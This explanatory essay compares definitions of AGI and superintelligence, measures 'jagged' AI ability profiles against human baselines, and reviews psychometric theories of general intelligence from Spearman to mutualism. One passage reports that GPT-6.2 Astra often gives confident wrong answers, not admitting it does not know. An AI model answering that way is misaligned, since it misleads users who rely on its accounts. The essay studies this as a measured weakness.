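# What the structure of human abilities says about uneven AI systems and claims of AGI

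## AGI, superintelligence and uneven AI abilities

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across the range of mental abilities. Its opposite is narrow AI, such as a chess program that beats every grandmaster but cannot read a sentence. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) trace the term to a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud on military technology. They credit Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel with popularizing it among computer scientists from 2001. Few people used the term at first. Goertzel told the science journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), that anyone who talked of building real thinking machines in the 1990s was considered a nutcase. AGI is now a stated goal of some of the largest AI companies, and in September 2026 OpenAI suggested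 that it might have arrived with its new model, GPT-6 Astra.

Whether a system has achieved AGI depends on the definition of AGI. Current definitions share a general idea but differ on which people the system must match, at which abilities, and how completely.

### Three standards for AGI

The standard closest to psychology is in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines an AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. The paper scores systems on ten broad abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory, hearing and speed. It derives these abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities. Each ability contributes 10% of the total, and only a system that scores 100% is an AGI. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025. The comparison is with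 what one educated person can usually do, and the paper expressly excludes the pooled knowledge of all educated people. It also leaves out motor skills and touch, and it makes no prediction about jobs, so a system could score 100% and still be unable to audit a bank.

OpenAI defines AGI by the work a system can do. Its 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition does not mention memory, perception or any other ability, so a system with a very strange mind could qualify as long as it did the work. Morris and colleagues see an advantage in using economic value, which can be measured, but they have two objections. The first is that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence are part of intelligence but may have no clear price. The second is that the definition seems to require companies to actually deploy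 the system, so a law against using it would stop it from being an AGI. The second objection is weaker, because a system can outperform accountants in a trial without any firm employing it. OpenAI has since become less specific. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), restates the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define the term.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a scale instead of a single threshold. They rate a system on performance, or depth, which is how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, or breadth, which is the range of tasks at which it reaches a given performance. A system is either narrow or general, and a general system gets the highest level it reaches on most non-physical tasks. The levels use percentiles, where a system at the 90th percentile scores higher than 90% of the comparison group.

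| Level | Name for a general system | Performance on most tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emerging AGI | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2 | Competent AGI | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert AGI | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4 | Exceptional AGI | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5 | Artificial superintelligence | Better than every human |

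From Level 2 upwards, the scale compares a system on each task with adults who have the relevant skill. Its written English, for example, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the scale harsher than it looks. If the tasks include translating Hungarian, reading X-rays and drafting wills, no living person reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most of them, so no one would count as a Competent AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this result by using a single educated adult as the comparison.

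The scale also lacks a pass mark. Morris and colleagues expect that a general system will have to pass a very high percentage of the tasks, though probably not all, since individual people are generally intelligent despite being inconsistent. They leave the exact figure and the list of tasks to later research. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for AI agents, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised the scale for treating generality as all or nothing, and proposed five degrees based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters. Google DeepMind itself has since produced a fuller list of the human abilities that an AGI should match, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which faults earlier efforts for covering too little of human cognition and for weak comparisons with people.

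The three standards can give different results for the same system. Suppose a system outperforms professionals at programming, contract law and diagnosis but retains nothing from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues give long-term memory storage a tenth of the score, so the system gets at most 90% and is not an AGI. It may well be an AGI under OpenAI's charter, if most valuable work doesn't require that kind of memory. Its status on the Google DeepMind scale is unclear, because it passes many tasks but Morris and colleagues regard the ability to learn new skills as a prerequisite for generality.

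### Superintelligence and the gap

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Level 5 of the Google DeepMind scale is slightly easier to reach, because a system only has to outperform every human, by any margin, over a wide range of tasks. Morris and colleagues add that such a system might do things no person can, such as communicate with animals. On either definition, superhuman skill at one thing is not enough. AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, outperforms the world's top scientists at this task, and Morris and colleagues class it as superhuman but narrow.

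Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence. Musser points out that a system's intelligence and its generality are separate matters. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word) were general but barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas concludes that AGI arrived with those models. Morris and colleagues reply that breadth must come with some reliability, and that a model which attempts mathematics but often gets it wrong does not yet qualify.

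The gap between the arrival of AGI and the arrival of superintelligence also depends on how AGI is defined. Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's definition at about Level 4, and Legg's older one, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, at about Level 2. A forecaster who uses OpenAI's definition will therefore date AGI later and report a shorter gap than one who uses Legg's, even if both expect the same events.

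### Where "jagged" comes from

Researchers noticed long ago that different tasks are hard for machines than for people. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) observed in *Mind Children* that high-level reasoning took relatively little computation and low-level perception took far more, so a machine could be superhuman at one task and struggle with another that looks basic. This observation is known as Moravec's paradox. It seems paradoxical because most people expect a task's difficulty for humans to predict its difficulty for machines.

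People began to call AI abilities "jagged" with the arrival of language models. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023; journal publication March 2026) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, then the most capable model available, and some had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. About half developed ideas for a new product through 18 tasks that the researchers judged to be within the model's abilities. In this half, the consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers. The other half used figures and interviews to work on a business problem. The researchers had picked this problem because it was beyond the model's abilities. Of the consultants without AI, 84% got it right, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of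 those who also had the introduction.

The "jagged frontier" is the boundary between tasks where AI helps and tasks where it harms. It is jagged because tasks that seem equally hard to a professional can lie on opposite sides of it. The experiment provides good evidence that such pairs exist, but it cannot show how common they are, because the researchers chose each task for the side they expected it to be on. It also measured people working with a model rather than the model alone.

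Later authors have applied the word "jagged" to the systems themselves. Any list of scores on different abilities (an ability profile) has highs and lows, including a person's. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines jaggedness by comparing a system's scores with those of a sample of people, the human baseline. A system is smooth if its profile has the same pattern of highs and lows as the baseline, and jagged if its pattern differs markedly.

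### Measuring a jagged profile

Comparing a mark in a mathematics exam with a mark on visual puzzles requires a common unit, usually based on the spread of human scores. The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their average. IQ tests, for example, have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. A z-score is the number of standard deviations a score lies above or below the average, so an IQ of 130 has a z-score of +2. If scores follow the bell curve, each z-score corresponds to a percentile, and an IQ of 130 is at about the 98th.

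Morris and colleagues (2026) measure a model's jaggedness as the standard deviation of its z-scores across tests, where each z-score is the number of human standard deviations between the model's score and the human average. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which gives a z-score of (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = +1.99, or roughly the top 3% of people. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8, and the model scored 41%, which gives a z-score of −1.02, or about the bottom 16%. Its jaggedness across the two tests is 1.50. A system that beat people by the same number of standard deviations on every test would have a jaggedness of zero. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, had z-scores of +2.29 and +0.47, and a jaggedness of 0.91.

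Morris and colleagues offer these numbers to illustrate the method, but they also illustrate two of its problems. Only the mathematics exam used a human sample made up of experts, so a z-score of +1 means something different on the exam than on the puzzles. The exam also has a maximum of 15 marks, and a perfect paper gives a z-score of only +2.50, which Gemini 3 Pro nearly reached. Once a model reaches that maximum, it can become much better at mathematics without raising its z-score, and any progress on the puzzles will make its profile look more even than it is.

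A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that describes how closely two measurements rise and fall together across a group. Height and weight correlate positively because taller people tend to be heavier. A correlation can't be calculated from just one person's height and weight.

### Peaks and low points in 2026

By late 2026, the strongest mathematical abilities of AI systems were far beyond what a school competition can measure. AI systems proved results that had been famous open problems for decades. When OpenAI presented *GPT-6 Astra*, it reported a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a collection of research-level problems, and said that the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems.

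Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a conspicuous weakness, which is that it often guesses when it does not know the answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranked the model second in the world overall and second for factual knowledge. On the firm's *AA-Omniscience* test, however, the model at its maximum effort setting gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it did not get right. The other 41% were partial answers and refusals. If a model got 60 questions out of 100 right, a rate of 59% would mean about 24 wrong answers and 16 partial answers or refusals.

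This ability does not always improve along with the others. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a guessing rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra gained five points on the firm's overall index but guessed more often. A low rate does not show that a model is capable, either. The lowest rate on the firm's list, 1%, belonged to a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, and a program that refused every question would have a rate of zero. The 59% is also not a z-score, because the ranking compares models with one another and not with people. Still, definitions of AGI include knowing what one does not know. Hendrycks and colleagues count avoiding made-up answers as part of memory retrieval, and Morris and colleagues include awareness of one's own limits among the abilities that a test of AGI should cover.

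The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judged from use rather than measurement that the same model solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. The order of the leading models can change even between two technical fields. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record on the mathematics index of the research group Epoch AI but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

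### Two open questions

Can the psychology of human abilities settle whether a system with a profile like this is general? Psychologists have studied for over a century how abilities correlate across people, how to classify them, and how uneven they can be within one person. Hendrycks and colleagues already use their classification. It is less clear whether findings about people apply to machines, or whether they can supply the pass mark that Morris and colleagues left open.

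The time between AGI and superintelligence depends on how the definition of AGI treats uneven abilities. If a system counts as an AGI only when its weakest ability reaches the human level, its other abilities may be far above that level by then, and superintelligence may follow soon. If strengths can make up for weaknesses, AGI comes earlier and the wait for superintelligence is longer.

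## How human mental abilities are correlated and classified

Hendrycks and colleagues score AI systems on ten abilities taken from a classification that psychologists built by studying how test scores correlate across people. The work goes back to the British psychologist Charles Spearman, who in 1904 compared preparatory-school boys' results in Classics, French, English and mathematics. He also included the boys' musical ability and how well they could tell apart two nearly identical notes, two measures that seemed to have little to do with schoolwork.

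All fifteen correlations between the six measures were positive, ranging from 0.40 (music and telling notes apart) to 0.83 (Classics and French). Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. People who do better than average on one mental test tend to do better than average on the others, though there are many exceptions. Spearman mentions that the best musician in the school was a poor scholar.

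The main group had only 22 boys, and in a group that small a true correlation of 0.5 can easily come out as 0.3 or 0.7. Spearman also drew too strong a conclusion. Random errors in two tests weaken the correlation between them, so Spearman used a formula to estimate the correlation without those errors. For general intelligence and a general ability to discriminate sensations, the formula gave values slightly above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. Spearman averaged them with results from a second method, got 1.00, and concluded that the two abilities coincide completely. More likely, the correction magnified the noise in a small sample. The positive manifold has held up far better than this conclusion.

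### From correlations to a general factor

Factor analysis explains many correlations by a few underlying dimensions. The simplest version has only one, the general factor, or g. It treats each test score as the sum of a part that depends on g and a part, including random error, that is specific to that test. A test's loading is its correlation with g.

Suppose four tests have these loadings: vocabulary 0.8, arithmetic 0.7, mental rotation 0.6 and crossing out symbols against the clock 0.5. In z-scores, a person's vocabulary score is 0.8 times their g plus 0.6 times a specific part. (The 0.6 keeps the variance, the square of the standard deviation, at 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.) Their arithmetic score is 0.7 times the same g plus a different specific part. The specific parts are uncorrelated with g and with each other, so the two scores share only g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings,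 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The correlation between any other two of the tests is also the product of their loadings.

| | Arithmetic (0.7) | Rotation (0.6) | Crossing out (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary (0.8) | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic (0.7) | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Rotation (0.6) | | | 0.30 |

A researcher sees only the correlations and has to work out the loadings from them. To find the loading of vocabulary, the researcher can multiply its correlations with two other tests, divide by the correlation between those two, and take the square root. One pair of tests gives 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. Using arithmetic and crossing out instead gives 0.56 × 0.40 / 0.35, which is also 0.64. If different pairs gave very different answers, one dimension would not be enough to explain the scores. The answers never agree perfectly in real data, so a computer program looks for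 the loadings that best fit all the correlations.

The correlations among Spearman's four school subjects nearly fit a single factor. If one factor explains the correlations among four tests, you can split the tests into two pairs, multiply the two pairs' correlations, and get the same product for every split. Pairing classics with French and English with mathematics gives 0.83 × 0.64 = 0.53. The other two pairings give 0.52 and 0.47.

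The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance that g explains. In the invented example, the shares are 64%, 49%, 36% and 25%, so g explains 43.5% of the variance on average. The remaining 56.5% comes from specific ability and error. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which applies the same kind of analysis to AI models, reports that g usually explains 40 to 60% of the variance in people.

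The example's figure, near the bottom of that range, is not quite comparable with it, because the 40 to 60% refers to the first principal component. This is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their total variance as possible, including some of the variance specific to each test. The first principal component of the four invented tests would capture about 57%. With so few tests, this method overstates g, because even four completely unrelated tests would give 25%.

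Other studies report g's share of the common variance, which makes g look even larger because it leaves out whatever is specific to single tests. In *Exploratory Factor Analyses of the French WISC-V (WISC-VFR) for Five Age Groups*, a study of a widely used intelligence test for children, g accounts for 64% of the common variance among 12- and 13-year-olds. But all the factors together explain only 51.5% of the total variance, so g accounts for about a third of the total.

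### The evidence for g

Psychologists have found the positive manifold almost everywhere they have looked for it. The American psychologist John Carroll spent over a decade reanalysing more than 460 sets of test scores that had appeared between 1925 and 1987, and published his results in 1993. *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities* lists the 19 countries the scores came from, and South Africa is the only African country among them. The evidence is broad, but most of it comes from industrialised countries with Western-style schools.

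The g factor seems to depend little on which tests a researcher chooses. In 2004 Wendy Johnson and colleagues gave three different collections of tests, or batteries, to the same people and extracted a g from each. The three g factors were completely correlated. *Still just 1 g* (2008) repeats the comparison with five batteries and 500 Dutch seamen. These batteries had few verbal tests and many tests of perception and dexterity, yet nearly all the correlations between their g factors were at least 0.95. The exceptions, the lowest of which was 0.77, all involved the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which consists of four similar kinds of puzzle. This suggests that a narrow set of tests measures g less accurately.

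Some of this agreement follows from the positive manifold alone. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.4, the total score on ten of them will correlate at 0.87 with the total on any other ten, whatever the cause of the correlations. The figures of 0.95 and above are for factors estimated with random error removed, so people's actual scores on two batteries will agree less closely. Still, the studies make it hard to argue that each battery has its own "general" factor.

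g also predicts how well people do at school. Ian Deary and colleagues followed more than 70,000 English children, and Marginal Revolution's *Intelligence predicts educational achievement pretty well* (2019) reproduces their main results. The children's g at age 11 correlated at 0.81 with their general level of achievement in national exams at 16. It accounted for 58.6% of the variance in mathematics results but only 18.1% in art and design. The 0.81 is a correlation between two underlying factors, again without random error, and both came from formal tests, which probably raises it. For school grades, the corrected correlation across 240 samples is 0.54.

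The evidence about work is more disputed. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between general ability and job performance at 0.51. That figure included an upward adjustment, because people who are hired tend to differ less in ability than those who applied, and this narrower spread lowers the correlation. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2021), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had adjusted too much, and arrived at 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combines 153 samples from this century, totalling 40,740 people, and puts the correlation at 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after them. Ability accounts for 26% of the variance in performance if the correlation is 0.51, and about 5% if it is 0.22.

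Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, reply that the low figures rest on supervisors' ratings, which may miss what employees know and can do. In a large US Army study, general ability correlated at only 0.15 with ratings by supervisors and peers but at 0.65 with general soldiering proficiency. That comparison is a little unfair, because the measure of proficiency included tests of job knowledge, and people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. Hands-on tests of military tasks avoid most of this problem, and Cucina and Hayes report that general ability correlated with these at 0.44 or 0.55, depending on which ability scores they use. So g seems to predict how well people can do a job much better than it predicts how their supervisors rate them. The argument continues in *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski,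 Cucina and colleagues, 2025), which again defends the use of such tests in hiring and admissions.

### Broad and narrow abilities

Spearman had already noticed that one factor is not enough. When he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones, the tests in each language had something in common that the other pair lacked. He calculated that the shared elements of the two languages overlapped by 74%, leaving 26% specific to each language.

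The American psychologist Louis Thurstone built a rival theory around such groups of tests. In 1938 he proposed seven "primary mental abilities", including verbal fluency, spatial visualisation and perceptual speed, in place of a single general ability. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) points out that the two theories need not conflict. If the primary abilities correlate with each other, a second factor analysis can treat them as tests and find a g above them. Much of the disagreement is then about which level of the hierarchy deserves attention.

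Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences, a more radical alternative, lists separate musical, spatial, linguistic and interpersonal intelligences, among others. Gardner did not derive the list from correlations between test scores. In the school Spearman studied, musical ability correlated at 0.51 to 0.63 with every academic subject, so it is a poor example of a separate intelligence if "separate" means uncorrelated. Gardner's list is more useful as a reminder of what the usual tests leave out. Factor analysis cannot discover an ability that nobody tested, and few test batteries measure how well people understand each other.

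Carroll's survey led to a hierarchy with three levels, or strata. At the top is g. Below it Carroll placed eight broad abilities, and below those about 70 narrow ones, such as the speed of naming pictures. Raymond Cattell and John Horn had developed a similar list of broad abilities, starting from Cattell's distinction between fluid intelligence, which people use to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, which depends on what they have learned. CHC theory combines the two schemes. These are ten of its broad abilities:

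| Broad ability | Example of a task |
|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning (Gf) | Work out the rule behind a set of shapes |
| Crystallised knowledge (Gc) | Explain what a word means |
| Working memory (Gwm) | Repeat a list of numbers in reverse |
| Learning (Gl) | Memorise the names of unfamiliar figures |
| Retrieval fluency (Gr) | Name as many animals as possible in a minute |
| Visual processing (Gv) | Recognise a block after turning it in the mind |
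| Auditory processing (Ga) | Identify a word with some of its sounds missing |
| Processing speed (Gs) | Cross out matching symbols quickly |
| Quantitative knowledge (Gq) | Solve arithmetic problems |
| Reading and writing (Grw) | Spell words and correct sentences |

The number of broad abilities varies with the version of CHC theory. *Giftedness*, a 2026 review, describes an update with 16, while *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication* describes a version with nine broad abilities and more than 100 narrow ones. Anyone who bases a test of AGI on CHC theory has to decide which list to use and how finely to divide it.

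In *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (2023), for example, Kevin McGrew analysed the scores of 1,618 Americans aged 14 to 19 on 46 tests, finishing a project he and Carroll had begun weeks before Carroll died in 2003. He found one large general factor (g) and ten smaller ones, nearly all of which match broad abilities in the table. Every test loaded positively on g, from 0.25 to 0.86, and 35 of the 46 loaded at 0.50 or higher.

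Studies disagree about which broad ability is closest to g, so it is unclear which one a tester should use to stand in for it. In McGrew's data, crystallised knowledge has a loading of 0.89 on g and fluid reasoning 0.83. Other researchers find fluid reasoning statistically indistinguishable from g. In two nationally representative samples, Kaufman (2012) found that fluid reasoning was the broad ability most strongly linked to g, but the single tests most strongly linked to g were tests of knowledge. In *More than “just 1 g”?*, Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026) call this the "g paradox". They suggest that one reasoning puzzle can capture only a small part of fluid reasoning, whereas a vocabulary test is a good guide to everything a person has learned.

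### Criticism of CHC theory

Canivez and Youngstrom (2019), in *Challenges to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll Theory*, object that CHC theory combines two contradictory theories. Carroll and Horn grouped tests in similar ways, but they used different statistical methods and disagreed about whether g belongs at the top of the hierarchy. Carroll believed in g, while Horn thought it was a statistical abstraction that corresponds to no real ability.

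McGrew, who helped to establish CHC theory, largely concedes this point. In his account, the test developer Richard Woodcock negotiated the shared name in 1999 for practical reasons, while publishers were preparing two new intelligence tests. Carroll and Horn were both later annoyed that people took the name for a formal agreement. McGrew now recommends the plural, "CHC theories". His concession matters little for a test of AGI that uses only the broad abilities, which Carroll and Horn both accepted. It matters more if its designers cite CHC theory as evidence that general intelligence is one thing.

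A second criticism concerns the broad abilities. McGill and Dombrowski (2019) point to independent studies in which many intelligence tests fail to fit the CHC model, even as publishers use it to offer more and more separate scores. In recent German data from *Structural validity of the German WISC-V beyond primary assessment*, g accounts for 69.8% of the common variance, while each narrower factor accounts for 1.3% to 11.9%. Only processing speed is distinct enough from g to meet the usual minimum for its own score. In the French version of the test, the scores of 12- and 13-year-olds do not even separate perceptual reasoning from working memory.

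These results show that we should be cautious about interpreting a child's separate scores on one test. They are weaker evidence that the separate abilities don't exist, because a test with only two or three tasks per ability can't distinguish each ability well from g. With 46 tests, McGrew did separate reasoning, working memory and visual processing.

Critics have also complained of circularity, because McGrew and his co-authors designed the Woodcock-Johnson tests around the theory and then used the scores to confirm it. McGrew's 46 tests come from that series. He accepts that the complaint was fair in the early years, but argues that it no longer holds because other data also support the theory. His best example is a study of six batteries, with more than 3,900 people, which supported the CHC classification of 65 out of 66 tests. That is good evidence that the groups of tests are real,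 at least among the kinds of task that psychologists put in intelligence tests.

### Weaker correlations among abler people

In 1927 Spearman suggested that mental tests correlate less among people of high ability than among people of low ability, and called this the law of diminishing returns. Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel revived the idea in 1989, when they found the highest correlations in the groups with the lowest IQs. If they are right, g accounts for less of the variation in test scores among people of high ability, and their strengths are more specialised.

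The claim is harder to test than it looks because choosing people by their g narrows the range of g in the group, which automatically lowers the correlations. If everyone in the group had the same g, it couldn't produce any correlation at all. A common solution is to divide people by their scores on one test and then study their scores on the others. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* reports such a study of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren. Among children with low verbal reasoning scores, the first principal component of seven other tests explained 43.6% of the variance, compared with 36.2% among those with high scores. Dividing the children by spatial or numerical ability gave similar differences, of five to seven percentage points.

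*Spearman's law of diminishing returns* (Blum and Holling, 2017) combined 408 studies from a hundred years of research. On average, correlations and loadings on g fell as ability rose, as the law predicts, and the effect stayed nearly constant over the century. But according to *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, only a little more than half of the studies directly confirmed the law, and critics have complained that Blum and Holling left out recent studies with better statistical methods. *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood* (Arden and Plomin, 2007) tested a large sample of British twins and found a stronger g in the less able half at ages 7, 9 and 10, but most of the differences were too small to rule out chance.

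The tests may also create the effect. Fogarty and Stankov (1995) pointed out in *Challenging the "Law of Diminishing Returns"* that many of the supporting studies used people with IQs below 78 as the low group, and tests so easy that they couldn't distinguish between able people. When most of a group gets nearly full marks, their scores vary too little to correlate strongly. Sorjonen and Melin (2020) showed by simulation in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance* that illness or lack of motivation could have a similar result. A child who is ill on exam day does badly on every test, which raises the correlations among low scorers.

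The effect probably exists but is small. Among the high-scoring Irish children, the first component still explained between 36% and 46% of the variance, so g does not disappear in the more able half of a population. It is harder to know whether g weakens much further among experts, because large samples of people at the 99th percentile are rare and ordinary tests are too easy for them. Yet the higher levels of the Google DeepMind scale compare an AI system with these people.

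## What the general factor says about a single mind

The g factor describes the main dimension along which people differ in ability. Correlations between test scores cannot show on their own that each mind relies on one main mechanism for every kind of thinking, because several very different kinds of mind would produce the same correlations. The claim that a human mind is general because it has g, and that a machine would need something similar to be general too, assumes such a mechanism and so needs other evidence.

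### g as a summary and g as a mechanism

Psychologists use the letter g for two things. Psychometric g is a statistical summary of the positive correlations between mental tests. Psychological g is a supposed cause of those correlations, a single capacity that some people have more of than others. Hardly anyone disputes psychometric g, but Krakauer points out that several theories of intelligence accept it and deny psychological g.

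*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) illustrates the difference with lakes. Suppose ecologists measure the water quality and the variety of plants and animals in many small lakes, and find that a lake that does well on one measure tends to do well on the others. Factor analysis would produce a general factor of lake health, even if no single quantity in each lake cleaned the water and fed the fish. The measures could be correlated because clean water helps the plants, which shelter the fish, and so on.

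### Spearman's common cause

Spearman thought that a kind of mental energy caused the positive manifold. Later psychologists have proposed processing speed, working memory, brain size and the efficiency of neurons instead. In each case, the reasoning is that if one quantity contributes to every test, people who have more of it will tend to do better on all of them.

According to van der Maas and colleagues, ample evidence shows that such quantities matter for intelligence, but psychologists have not agreed that any one of them is the single cause of g. Serpico and Frixione (2018), in *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?*, add that studies linking g to properties of the brain often fail to replicate. The lack of agreement after a century of searching is evidence against a single cause, but it is not decisive, because several of these quantities could contribute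 to every test at once.

### Thomson's overlapping elements

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that tests can correlate without any common cause. He assumed that the mind has many small, independent elements and that each test uses a sample of them. Two tests then correlate because their samples overlap.

Test scores can produce a general factor even when no single element contributes to every test. Suppose six elements vary independently, and equally widely, across people. A vocabulary test uses elements 1, 2, 3 and 4, an arithmetic test uses 3, 4, 5 and 6, and a rotation test uses 1, 2, 5 and 6. A person's score on each test is the sum of its four elements. Any two tests share two of their four elements, so they correlate at 2/4 = 0.5. Factor analysis finds a general factor on which every test has a loading of 0.71 (the square root of 0.5), although each element contributes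 to only two of the three tests.

With more elements, Thomson's theory can reproduce the four invented tests that illustrated g, with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Suppose there are 100 elements, and each test uses a random selection: 64 for vocabulary, 49 for arithmetic, 36 for mental rotation and 25 for crossing out symbols. Vocabulary and arithmetic share 31.4 elements on average (64% of 49). Their correlation is the number of shared elements divided by the square root of 64 × 49, or 31.4 / 56 = 0.56, the same as the loadings on g gave. The other five correlations also match. On average, fewer than three of the 100 elements contribute to all four tests.

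Van der Maas and colleagues report three objections to Thomson's theory from Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, two psychologists who defended g. Some very narrow tests load highly on g, although the theory implies that a narrow test should use few elements. Repeating numbers forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards, while some tasks that look unrelated correlate strongly. Brain damage can also destroy one specific ability, whereas the theory seems to predict a general decline. A supporter of Thomson could answer the first two objections by saying that a test's appearance is a poor guide to the elements it uses, so a narrow-looking test may use many. But nobody can count the elements, so this answer would fit any result. The objection from brain damage is harder to answer if the elements of each ability are scattered across the brain than if they lie close together.

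### Process overlap

In 2016 the psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory, which is more specific about what the tests share. It holds that most tests require executive processes, such as controlling attention and keeping information in mind, while verbal or spatial processes contribute to far fewer. In this theory, people's scores on different tests correlate because the tests draw on the same executive processes, and g is only a summary of those correlations.

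Kovacs and Conway also assume that strength in one kind of process cannot make up for weakness in another while someone is solving a problem. Suppose a person's chance of solving a puzzle is the chance of getting the executive part right times the chance of getting the specific part right. Suppose also that the person gets the specific part right 90% of the time on spatial puzzles and 60% of the time on verbal ones. If the executive chance is 90%, the person solves 81% of the spatial puzzles and 54% of the verbal ones. If it is 30%, the figures are 27% and 18%, so the gap shrinks from 27 percentage points to 9. Weak executive processes therefore act as a bottleneck that holds down every score. This could explain why test scores correlate somewhat more strongly among less able people.

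### Abilities that help each other grow

Thomson located the cause of the correlations in the tests, which overlap. Van der Maas and colleagues locate it in childhood. A better memory helps a child to learn better strategies, and better strategies make memory more efficient. Language and reasoning may support each other in the same way. The theory is called mutualism, after relationships between species that benefit both, and its equation for the growth of each ability comes from ecology:

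dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, and dxᵢ/dt is its growth rate, which depends on aᵢ. Kᵢ is the limit the ability would reach without help, perhaps because of the size or speed of the brain system behind it. Mᵢⱼ is the amount of help ability i gets from ability j. The first term on the right-hand side describes growth that slows as the ability approaches its own limit, and the second adds up the help from the other abilities.

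Growth stops when the right-hand side equals zero, or xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ. The final level of an ability is therefore its own limit plus what the other abilities add. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated people with 16 abilities, an average limit of 3 and every M set to 0.05. The other 15 abilities each add 0.05x to an average ability, so its final level is x = 3 + 15 × 0.05x, which gives x = 12, four times what it would reach alone.

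The limits in this simulation were unrelated, so a person with a high limit for memory was no more likely to have a high limit for language. The abilities are correlated because they help each other. If someone's limit for memory is one point higher, their memory ends up 1.14 points higher, and each of the other 15 abilities ends up 0.19 points higher. Each of the 16 limits affects every ability in this way, so the equation implies a correlation of 0.51 between any two abilities. The simulation of 1,000 people gave correlations close to 0.5, and a single general factor fitted them well.

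For comparison, van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people whose abilities did not help each other but had limits that correlated at 0.5, as limits with a common cause would. The correlations between abilities were again near 0.5, and a single factor again fitted well. When they removed both the help and the correlation between limits, the abilities no longer correlated. They could also produce something like the hierarchy of broad abilities by making abilities help others in the same group more than those in different groups.

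In the mutualism simulation, people can have the same overall score for different reasons. One may have an unusually high limit for memory, another may have an unusually high limit for language, and a third may have no low limits. No single quantity inside these simulated people corresponds to g.

The simulations prove that mutualism can produce a positive manifold, but not that it does so in real children. Van der Maas and colleagues chose the value of 0.05 arbitrarily, and in some cases their model implies exactly the same correlations as a one-factor model. In those cases, adult test data can't distinguish the two. Studies of development are more informative. In 1949 Nancy Bayley found essentially no correlation between children's test scores in their first three years and their scores at 18. Mutualism predicts this, because in the model an ability's starting level doesn't affect its final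 level. A defender of a common cause can reply that tests for babies and adults measure different things.

### A shared capacity to learn

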